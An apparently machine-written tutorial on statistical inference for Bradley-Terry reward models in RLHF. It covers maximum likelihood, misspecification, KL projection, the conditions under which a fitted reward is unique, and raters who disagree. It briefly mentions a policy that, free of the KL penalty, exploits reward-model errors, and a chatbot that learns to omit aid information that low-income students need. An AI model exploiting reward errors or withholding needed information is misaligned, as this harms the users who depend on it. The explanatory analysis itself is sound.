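# Statistical inference for reward models fitted to misspecified, non-stationary preference data

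## How is a reward model fitted to human comparisons?

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. Developers of language models show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the function to their choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers can often replace the human judge with an automatic checker for mathematics and code, but mostly not for tone, helpfulness or safety.

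Fitting a reward model is a statistical estimation problem, usually based on the model of pairwise choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Statisticians understand the fit well when people choose as the model assumes and each choice is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Preference data for language models don't satisfy either condition very well, so it is much less clear what the fitted scores estimate or how uncertain they are. We start with the case where both conditions hold, since the other cases are departures from it.

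### The training loop

The loop starts from a language model that already follows instructions tolerably well, usually because its developers have trained it on answers that people wrote. Statistically, this model is a policy π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The developers draw prompts from some collection and sample two responses to each, from one policy or from several. A rater, typically a paid contractor, reads both and picks one. The developers fit r to the choices collected so far, and then adjust the policy to maximise

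$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the mean score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty: the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model from which training began, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from certain kinds of response. A policy free to wander would sooner or later find responses that score well by mistake. Finally, the new policy supplies responses for the next batch of comparisons, and the loop begins again.

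*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) ran this loop on simulated robots and Atari games, with contractors comparing video clips one or two seconds long. Five years later *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Most of those comparisons involved responses from policies that had not yet met a reward model, and some involved responses from policies that had. At Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes roughly weekly turns of the loop over about five weeks. Meta's Llama 2 followed a similar rhythm, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and its developers kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons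 in the mixture throughout. So the data behind a reward model are often a pile of batches, each from a different policy. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy itself to the comparisons, a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced.)

### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

Raters disagree. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A sensible model therefore predicts the probability of a choice and not the choice itself. Under the Bradley-Terry model this probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

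$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring the first response equal its reward minus the second response's reward. The first response has a 50% chance of being preferred when this difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution gives a slightly different model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The shape of the curve is therefore an assumption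 about how raters differ, and the logistic version is justified partly by its mathematical convenience. It remains the usual choice, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes maximum likelihood under a model of this type as the standard pipeline.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters θ that make the observed choices most probable. With n comparisons, where raters chose response $y_{w,i}$ over response $y_{l,i}$, the quantity to maximise is

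$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

The loss on a comparison is close to zero when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected response far higher. The formula does not allow for ties. Anthropic's 2022 data set left out ties and comparisons in which raters expressed only the weakest available preference, so a model fitted to it describes choices only between responses for which a rater had a clear preference.

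The smallest possible case can be worked by hand. Take one prompt, two responses A and B, and 100 raters, of whom 70 choose A. The only unknown is the difference d = r(A) − r(B), and the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(d) = 70 \log \sigma(d) + 30 \log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The slope of the log-likelihood is 70 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the estimated reward difference is d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 10.85 and 10.

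### From one pair to many

Sun and colleagues point out that in real preference data a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. Its 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A reward model, however, has to score responses that nobody has compared, including ones that do not exist yet.

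Features make this possible. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers describing a prompt and response. In practice it comes from the last internal layer of a language model, and for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it has 4,096 entries. If the reward is linear in the features, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), then the reward difference is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \eta \cdot \big[\varphi(x,y_1) - \varphi(x,y_2)\big],$$

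and maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood becomes ordinary logistic regression, without an intercept, on feature differences. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall.

Suppose the model has only two features, length in hundreds of words and number of factual errors, with fitted coefficients 0.3 and −1.2. If one response is 200 words longer than the other and contains one more error, the reward difference is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model predicts that the longer response is preferred 35% of the time. Every comparison is used to fit the same two coefficients, so a vote about a recipe affects the predicted preference between two poems.

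Developers usually replace the language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the entire network, so the features change along with the coefficients. Most of the exact theory holds the features fixed. Sun and colleagues extend it to multilayer networks on top of fixed features, showing that predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the true reward is smooth enough and the training comes close to the best attainable fit.

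The general model has the same ambiguity as the hand-worked example. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, and therefore the likelihood too. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that within-prompt comparisons therefore identify rewards only up to a shift that may vary from prompt to prompt. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the length of the question, cancels when the rewards are subtracted, so its coefficient is arbitrary.

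This does not harm training. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that rewards differing only by such a shift lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. But it means that scores can't be compared across prompts, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

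### How precise is the fit when the model is right?

The estimand is the population quantity we want to know, which in the example is the true log-odds that raters of this kind prefer A to B. The estimator is the rule that turns data into a guess, here the logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses. Another 100 raters might have given A 66 wins or 75, and the same estimator would then have returned 0.66 or 1.10.

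An estimator is consistent if its estimates approach the estimand as data accumulate. It is asymptotically normal if, in large samples, its estimates across repetitions of the study would form a bell curve around the estimand, with a width that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. The standard deviation of that bell curve is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and intervals built this way contain the estimand in 95% of repetitions.

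The width of the bell curve comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If the peak is sharp, slightly different parameter values fit the data noticeably worse. A comparison that A wins with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the information about d. At p = 0.7 that is 0.21, so 100 comparisons of the same pair contribute 21, and the standard error is 1/√21, about 0.22. The 95% interval for the reward difference runs from 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to a 60% to 78% chance that A wins. Four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error.

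With features, the same calculation produces a matrix. Write Δφ for the feature difference in a comparison and p for its true choice probability. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct with true coefficients η*, and the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, the textbook result is

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\eta - \eta^*) \;\to\; N\big(0,\; I^{-1}\big), \qquad I = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\varphi^{\top}\big].$$

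The estimator is consistent and asymptotically normal, and its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which exists only after removing features that always cancel between the two responses. Each comparison's weight in that matrix is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched and 0.0475 when raters split 95 to 5. The most informative pairs are therefore those whose responses differ a lot in their features but still divide raters. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this to choose which pairs to send to raters, for instance by minimizing the determinant of the variance matrix.

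The expectation in the formula is taken over the comparison distribution, which is how often raters see each prompt and pair of responses. Precision therefore depends on what the developers chose to compare, even when the model is correct. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a finite-sample bound. With d features and n comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), but the bound covers only directions in which the compared responses differed. The paper also constructs cases, with a correct model, in which a policy that always picks the top-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are collected. A reward model can therefore fit the comparisons well and still be unsafe to optimise. The paper's remedy is pessimism, which lowers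 the scores of the kinds of responses that the data hardly cover.

### Four assumptions that can fail

The textbook result assumes that some parameter value reproduces the true choice probabilities. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* modified the Bradley-Terry model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people keep making mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry it approaches 100% as the difference in reward grows. When no parameter value reproduces the true probabilities, the estimator ordinarily still converges, but to the KL projection, which is the closest approximation the model allows.

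Comparisons must also be independent of one another. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs were so correlated that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the developers shuffled them together as separate data points. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs still gives a consistent estimator if the corresponding ranking model is correct, though a less precise one than fitting whole rankings. However, a standard error calculated as if 36 pairs from one person were independent will usually be too small. Robust variance formulas exist to correct this.

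A third requirement is a fixed rule for choosing pairs, so that earlier answers do not affect which pairs are compared later. Anthropic's 2022 project deliberately did not meet this requirement. After a first batch of comparisons, the developers fitted a preference model (their term for a reward model) and used it to select the best of a set of candidate responses, usually 16. Raters then compared the selected responses, adding about 54,000 comparisons. Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of adaptive collection creates dependencies that often invalidate classical inference methods.

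Last, raters have to keep choosing with the same probabilities. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 blind votes between pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes declaring both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which is reassuring for Bradley-Terry fits because they use only decisive votes. But a rising standard also changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote, and a stable overall share does not guarantee that the choice probabilities stayed constant for every kind of prompt.

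## What does the fit converge to when the model is wrong?

Peter Huber showed in 1967 that, under very general conditions, the maximum likelihood estimator still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, built a unified theory on that result and stressed that the limit is the member of the model family closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved the corresponding theorem for preference data. Their short proof drops only the assumption that the model is correct, and still assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

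### From log-loss to KL projection

Maximising the log-likelihood is the same as minimising the average log-loss, which is the log-likelihood with its sign flipped, divided by n. As comparisons accumulate, this average approaches its expected value,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Two things are random here: which prompt and pair a rater sees, and which response the rater then picks. Fix the prompt and the pair for a moment. Write p* for the true probability that a rater chooses y₁ over y₂, and $p_\theta$ for the probability under the model. With probability p* the loss is −log $p_\theta$, and otherwise it is −log(1 − $p_\theta$), so the expected loss on this pair is

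$$-p^*\log p_\theta - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

Adding and subtracting the same expression with p* inside the logarithms splits it in two:

$$\underbrace{-p^*\log p^* - (1-p^*)\log(1-p^*)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p_\theta} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-p_\theta}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\theta)}.$$

The entropy is the loss that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities, because raters disagree with one another. It does not involve θ. The second term is zero if $p_\theta$ = p* and positive otherwise. Now let the prompt and pair vary again, averaging over the comparison distribution D:

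$$L(\theta) = C + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_1,y_2\})\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)\big].$$

Since C is constant, minimising the expected loss means minimising the average divergence. The fitted choice probabilities therefore approach the KL projection, and the parameter value that produces this projection is the pseudo-true parameter. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls it the "least false" value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the target of the fitting procedure. If the model is right, the divergence can reach zero and the least false choice probabilities are the true ones.

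The constant entropy term usually makes up most of the loss. When 70% of raters prefer A to B, the entropy is 0.611 nats, and a model that predicts 60% adds only 0.022 to the loss. Held-out loss is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a reward model is, unless we know how much the raters disagree.

A Bayesian fit converges to the same least false point. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves this for a linear Bradley-Terry model that may be wrong, under any fixed prior that covers the whole parameter space. With enough data, the posterior becomes very narrow around the best parameters of a wrong model. Hjort points out that other estimation methods generally have their own least false values, even when they would all agree under a correct model.

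### Averages match, but individual pairs need not

The loss on a pair has a simple slope. Its derivative with respect to the reward difference is $p_\theta$ − p*, the predicted probability minus the true one. For a linear reward with feature difference Δφ, the least false coefficients η° therefore satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\big(p^* - \sigma(\eta^\circ\!\cdot\Delta\varphi)\big)\,\Delta\varphi\,\big] = 0.$$

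There is one such equation for each feature in the model, and it means that choices simulated from the fitted model on the same pairs would have the same average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. For example, if the responses raters chose are on average 12 words longer than the ones they rejected, the chosen responses in the simulation would also be 12 words longer on average.

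When each response has its own score, the features are just labels that identify the responses. The condition then requires each response's expected total wins under the model to equal its actual total.

A small example shows what these equations do to a coefficient. Take raters who answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry, with a true coefficient of 1 on a single feature, quality. Half of the comparisons have a quality gap of 1 and half have a gap of 6. The raters choose the better response 70.8% of the time in the first group and 94.8% in the second. A plain Bradley-Terry model with coefficient 1 predicts 73.1% and 99.8%. The second prediction is expensive, because it treats as almost impossible something that happens in one comparison out of twenty. The least false coefficient turns out to be about 0.53, with predictions of 63.0% and 96.1%. The average divergence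 falls from 0.056 to 0.008, and the errors balance once each is weighted by its quality gap:

$$(0.708 - 0.630)\times 1 \;+\; (0.948 - 0.961)\times 6 \;\approx\; 0.$$

The estimator converges, but to roughly half of the coefficient that describes an attentive rater. This is an example of White's warning that the estimator may not be consistent for the parameters one cares about. Picking the best of 16 candidates is unaffected, because any positive coefficient ranks responses by quality correctly. But the size of the reward matters when training a policy under a KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by 0.53 has the same effect as almost doubling β, so the policy would move less than the developers intended.

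The balancing can also hide much worse errors. Suppose raters pick the longer response 80% of the time on how-to questions and 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The two kinds of question are equally common and have the same length differences. With length as the only feature, the least false coefficient is zero. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its predicted average length difference between winners and losers matches the observed one exactly, yet every prediction is off by 30 percentage points. Adding a feature for length on how-to questions would fix this, because the averages would then have to match for those questions separately. The condition guarantees a match only for features in the model, and only on average over the pairs the developers chose to compare.

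### When is there exactly one answer?

The argument so far takes for granted that the expected loss has a minimum, and that it has only one. For a linear reward this is mostly true. The loss on a pair is strictly convex in the reward difference, with second derivative $p_\theta$(1 − $p_\theta$), so it is a bowl with no separate valleys. Two conditions make it a proper bowl in every direction:

- The feature differences must vary in every direction, so that no combination of features always cancels. *The Missing Coefficients* states this as a requirement that the matrix E[ΔφΔφᵀ] be positive definite.
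- Raters must not be unanimous. If p* lies strictly between 0 and 1 on the compared pairs, very large coefficients eventually produce confident mistakes, and the loss goes up.

Convexity also makes convergence easy to prove. The average loss in the sample converges to the expected loss at each parameter value, and when the losses are convex, this is enough to make the minimizer converge too. Hjort uses this to prove that the logistic regression estimator converges to a unique least false value when the covariates are independent draws with a finite mean.

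With a separate score per response, the first condition is about a graph that has a dot for each response and a line between any two that raters compare. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if the graph is connected, the scores are unique once their average is fixed. If it falls into two pieces, adding 5 to every score in one piece doesn't change the prediction for any compared pair. In a typical preference data set, each response appears in a single comparison, so every compared pair is its own piece. Computing the scores from features links these pieces. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure that covers both cases. For separate scores, it is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature-difference matrix,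 rescaled by how the features vary where the model will be used.

A finite sample can fail even if the population is well behaved. If one response happens to win every comparison it appears in, the likelihood keeps rising as its score goes to infinity, and no maximum exists. For separate scores, the estimate exists if it is impossible to split the responses into two groups such that one group never loses to the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives a simple sufficient condition: the graph is connected, and on every compared pair each response wins at least once. Under a correct model with m responses and at least L comparisons per compared pair, this happens with probability at least

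$$1 - m(m-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L},$$

where κ is the odds that the strongest response beats the weakest. For ten responses and κ = 9, the bound is 54% at 50 comparisons per pair and 99.8% at 100.

Typical preference data are too sparse for this route, and a linear reward can also lack a finite best fit. The data are separated if some set of coefficients scores every chosen response above the rejected one. Scaling up those coefficients then always improves the fit. A linear reward on 4,096 features can separate any 4,096 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, whatever the raters chose. Developers avoid infinite scores by penalising large coefficients or stopping training early. The fit then approaches the KL projection only if the effect of the penalty or early stopping fades as the data grow.

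Neural networks lose uniqueness for a more basic reason. The loss is still convex in the reward differences, but these are no longer linear in the network's weights. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so there is a set of pseudo-true parameters rather than a single one. Such swaps are harmless because they leave the rewards unchanged, but when the model is wrong, the set can also include parameters that give different rewards. Suppose raters care equally about brevity and politeness, and a very small network can represent either one but not both. A network that tracks brevity and one that tracks politeness may then be equally close to the truth, and which one the developers get depends on the random seed. Such ties are less likely with larger networks, but no general theorem rules them out.

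Part of the linear theory carries over because the last layer of a reward model is normally linear. If training reaches a stationary point without a penalty, the averages match for the features the network has learned.

### When can a reward represent the choices exactly?

A model is wrong if no reward function has differences that give the true log-odds, or if one does but the chosen family doesn't contain it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the second case for direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Every policy implies a reward, but a language model with limited parameters can express only some rewards. Even if raters follow Bradley-Terry, DPO returns the KL projection of their true reward onto that restricted set, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

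The first case has an exact criterion. Fix a prompt, and write f(y, y′) for the frequency in the data of comparisons that y wins and y′ loses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that some reward reproduces the choice probabilities on all compared pairs if and only if there is a positive function h such that

$$\frac{f(y,y')}{f(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The left side is the odds that y beats y′. The criterion requires these odds to equal the value of h for y divided by its value for y′, and the reward is then r = log h. Taking logarithms gives back the Bradley-Terry formula, so the proof is short.

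The criterion is easier to check around a cycle. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and raters split evenly between A and C. If the odds factorised, multiplying the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would cancel every h and leave 1. Here the product is 7/3 × 7/3 × 1, or about 5.4, so no reward function fits exactly. Xing proves that, in general, an exact reward exists on a connected graph if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. The test fails in this example because the preference for A over C is weaker than the other two preferences imply, which can happen even if no rater has circular preferences.

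There is a way of producing data that guarantees factorisation. Draw the winner from one distribution p₊ and the loser, independently, from another distribution p₋. The odds of y over y′ are then

$$\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} \;\Big/\; \frac{p_+(y')}{p_-(y')},$$

which has the required form with h = p₊/p₋. If the source of winners writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the source of losers writes them 20% and 80% of the time, A beats B with odds of 6 to 1. The fitted reward is log(p₊/p₋), which is log 3 for A and log 0.5 for B.

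Pukdee and colleagues also prove a limited converse. Any choice probabilities that obey Bradley-Terry could have come from some scheme of independent winners and losers, but the actual data need not have come from one. For example, when a Bradley-Terry rater judges two responses drawn from the same policy, the winner and loser are usually dependent, yet the model is still correct. Independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the model to be correct.

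The result is most useful for synthetic comparisons, where developers label a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's response as the loser. If they draw the two responses independently, Bradley-Terry holds by construction. The estimated reward is then the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, so in effect it detects which model wrote the text. No test of fit can show whether it also measures quality well. Pukdee and colleagues mention that editing likely violates the independence condition, because the winner is then a corrected version of the loser, and Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model.

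### A synthetic check

The KL projection is unknown for real data, so Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data for which they knew it. They drew 16 random vectors to use as both prompts and responses, and used a two-layer neural network to define a true reward between −1 and 1 for every combination of prompt and response. One version of the data followed Bradley-Terry with this reward. For the other, they added a cycle to triples of responses, making raters slightly more likely to choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

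The shifts break the factorisation, so no reward can reproduce the second data set. However, each response gains as many wins from one neighbour as it loses to the other. Total wins stay the same, the first-order condition still holds at the original reward, and the KL projection does not move. The theory therefore predicts that both fits approach the same rewards, but that only one approaches the true choice probabilities. The researchers trained a network of the same design on each version and averaged over five random seeds:

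| Comparisons | Reward error, correct model | Reward error, wrong model | Probability error, correct model | Probability error, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

Reward error is the root-mean-square distance from the projection target, and probability error is the mean absolute error over pairs, in percentage points. As predicted, reward error shrinks at about the same pace under both models, and the wrong model's apparent advantage in the last row is within the noise between seeds. Probability error under the wrong model levels off at more than twice that of the correct model.

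The error does not flatten quite as the theory predicts. Under the wrong model it was still falling slowly at the largest sample, and under the correct model, where it should go to zero, it had nearly stalled at 2.8 points. Some of the remaining error presumably comes from the training procedure, so the persistent gap of about four points between the models is better evidence of misspecification than the flattening. The test was also mild, because the researchers chose the distortion to leave the target reward intact. Most distortions, like the random answers in the quality example, also change the target.

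### Near-even choices and least squares

The KL projection has no closed formula in general, but it has a simple approximation when raters are not far from evenly split. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. Let ℓ be the true log-odds on a pair and Δr the modelled reward difference. The two choice probabilities then differ by about (ℓ − Δr)/4, and the divergence between them is approximately

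$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,(\ell - \Delta r)^2.$$

Minimising the average divergence is thus nearly the same as minimising the average squared error in the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often raters see it. Xing proves that when each item has its own score, the comparison graph is connected, and no log-odds exceed ε in absolute value, the Bradley-Terry limit differs from the weighted least-squares solution by an error of order ε³.

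Least squares splits the log-odds into a part that some set of scores can represent and a remainder. With separate scores, the remainder consists entirely of circulation around cycles, and the fit discards it. In the example with A, B and C, and with all three pairs equally common, the least-squares scores are 0.282, 0 and −0.282:

| Pair | True log-odds | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part |
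|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.282 | 0.565 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.282 | 0.565 |
| C over A | 0 | −0.565 | 0.565 |

The exact KL projection has scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so the approximation is good. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 57% of the time, but the true rate is 70%. It predicts that A beats C 63% of the time, but raters are evenly split. A linear reward discards more, because the same expansion turns its fit into a least-squares regression of log-odds on feature differences. It therefore discards everything the features can't explain, including preferences that aren't cyclic.

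Discarding the cyclic part can change the ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, and on each pair most raters choose the better item. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. The least-squares scores are then 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C, which puts B on top. With ε = 0.4, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, but the exact projection predicts 47%. A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, while B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, so B has slightly more wins overall and gets the higher score. Xing attributes the uneven margins to differences in how closely raters attend to each pair, but the margins produce the reversal whatever their cause.

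The approximation gets worse as choices become more lopsided. If the two 70% preferences in the first example become 95% and A and C stay evenly matched, least squares gives A a score of 0.98, whereas the KL projection gives 0.66. This difference matters when comparing methods. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its Bradley-Terry scores as the unweighted least-squares projection of the log-odds. That is a sensible target under misspecification, but it differs from the target of maximum likelihood.

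The approximation can be more accurate on real votes than its assumptions suggest. Xing took 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models and fitted one score per model. The largest log-odds were near 1.8, which is far from even. The fit lost 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, and the one-eighth formula gave 0.0038. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the loss from misspecification was about 0.0013 bits, far smaller than the disagreement among voters. However, these votes pool many prompts and people, and each language model needs only one overall score. A reward model scores individual responses, so its misfit could be much larger.

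## What makes human preferences break the model?

A Bradley-Terry fit can go wrong for two reasons. First, the choice probabilities may follow a pattern that no reward function can reproduce. The fit then converges to the KL projection, and with enough data the gap between predicted and observed choices becomes visible. Second, a reward function may reproduce the choices exactly but measure something other than what the developers wanted, such as how much people benefit from a response on average. More data of the same kind cannot reveal this problem, because the predictions already match the choices. Both problems can arise even if every rater is perfectly consistent.

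### Careful and careless raters

Suppose all raters value responses the same way, but half of them read carefully and the other half click at random. The careful raters choose with log-odds equal to 4 times the reward difference. When the difference is 1, they pick the better response 98.2% of the time, so the pooled share is 74.1% and the pooled log-odds are 1.05. When the difference is 2, the careful raters are almost unanimous, but the pooled share rises only to 75.0% and the pooled log-odds to 1.098. The pooled log-odds can never exceed log 3, about 1.099, because the random clickers always give the worse response a quarter of all votes.

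If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the pooled log-odds are 1.05 for A over B and 1.05 for B over C. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A over C must be the sum, 2.10, so 89% of raters would prefer A. The true figure is 75%, so no reward function fits all three comparisons.

The log-odds therefore fail the cycle criterion, since they sum to 1.05 + 1.05 − 1.10 = 1.00 around the cycle instead of zero. Xing also shows how to construct the reward when every cycle sums to zero. One response gets a reward of zero, and any other response's reward is the sum of the log-odds along a path between the two responses. The choice of path doesn't matter, because two paths with different totals would together form a cycle that doesn't sum to zero.

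If raters see the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores for A, B and C are 0.74, 0 and −0.74. The model then predicts a 68% preference for A over B and for B over C, and 81% for A over C. All three probabilities are wrong, but the model still ranks the responses correctly.

Differences in reliability this large do occur. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. For each step in the true difference, the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Differences in taste can't explain the spread, because each choice had a right answer, though judging angles is not much like judging essays.

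### Raters who want different things

Suppose raters choose without noise but disagree about what is good. A is worth 1 more than B to 55% of them and 5 less to the other 45%. A wins 55% of comparisons, so A's fitted reward is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than B's. This reproduces the data perfectly, but A's mean utility is 1.70 lower than B's, since 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 5 = −1.70.

The example depends on how noisy the raters are. If each rater instead followed Bradley-Terry with these utilities, the 55% who prefer A would often choose B by mistake, while the 45% who prefer B would almost never choose A. A would then win only 41% of the time, and the fit would correctly favour B. But noise does not always correct the ranking. If we triple all the utility differences, A wins 52% of the time even with the noise, although its mean utility is now 5.1 lower than B's.

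*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need it.

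Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that mean utility is the right target because preference data determine each type of rater's reward only up to a constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on these arbitrary constants. Equal weights per person are then the natural choice. But Bradley-Terry measures each rater's reward in units of that rater's own noise. Someone who picks A over B 98% of the time gets a reward difference of about 4, whether because they care a great deal or because they read carefully. Averaging such rewards therefore gives careful people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that it could be dangerous to cater to a minority just because its preferences are extreme.

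### Why the fit counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They prove that, in the limit of infinite data, a Bradley-Terry fit aggregates over hidden context by ranking responses in order of their Borda counts. The Borda count, which comes from voting theory, is a response's average probability of winning against the alternatives. The theorem assumes that every response has its own score and that raters see all pairs equally often.

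The proof uses the condition that each response's predicted total wins must equal its actual total. If A has a higher fitted score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every other response, and more than an even chance against B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total.

The Borda count also omits how strongly raters prefer a response. When raters choose without noise, it is the response's average percentile in their personal rankings, so a rater who finds a response slightly better than the rest contributes the same amount as one who finds it far better. In one of the paper's simulations, responses are numbered from 0 to 1 and each has a mean utility equal to its number. Below 0.8, all raters get the same utility from a response. From 0.8 upwards, half of the raters get twice the mean and the other half get nothing. The fitted scores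 closely followed the Borda count, which puts the response with the highest mean utility, 1.0, level with one whose utility is 0.45.

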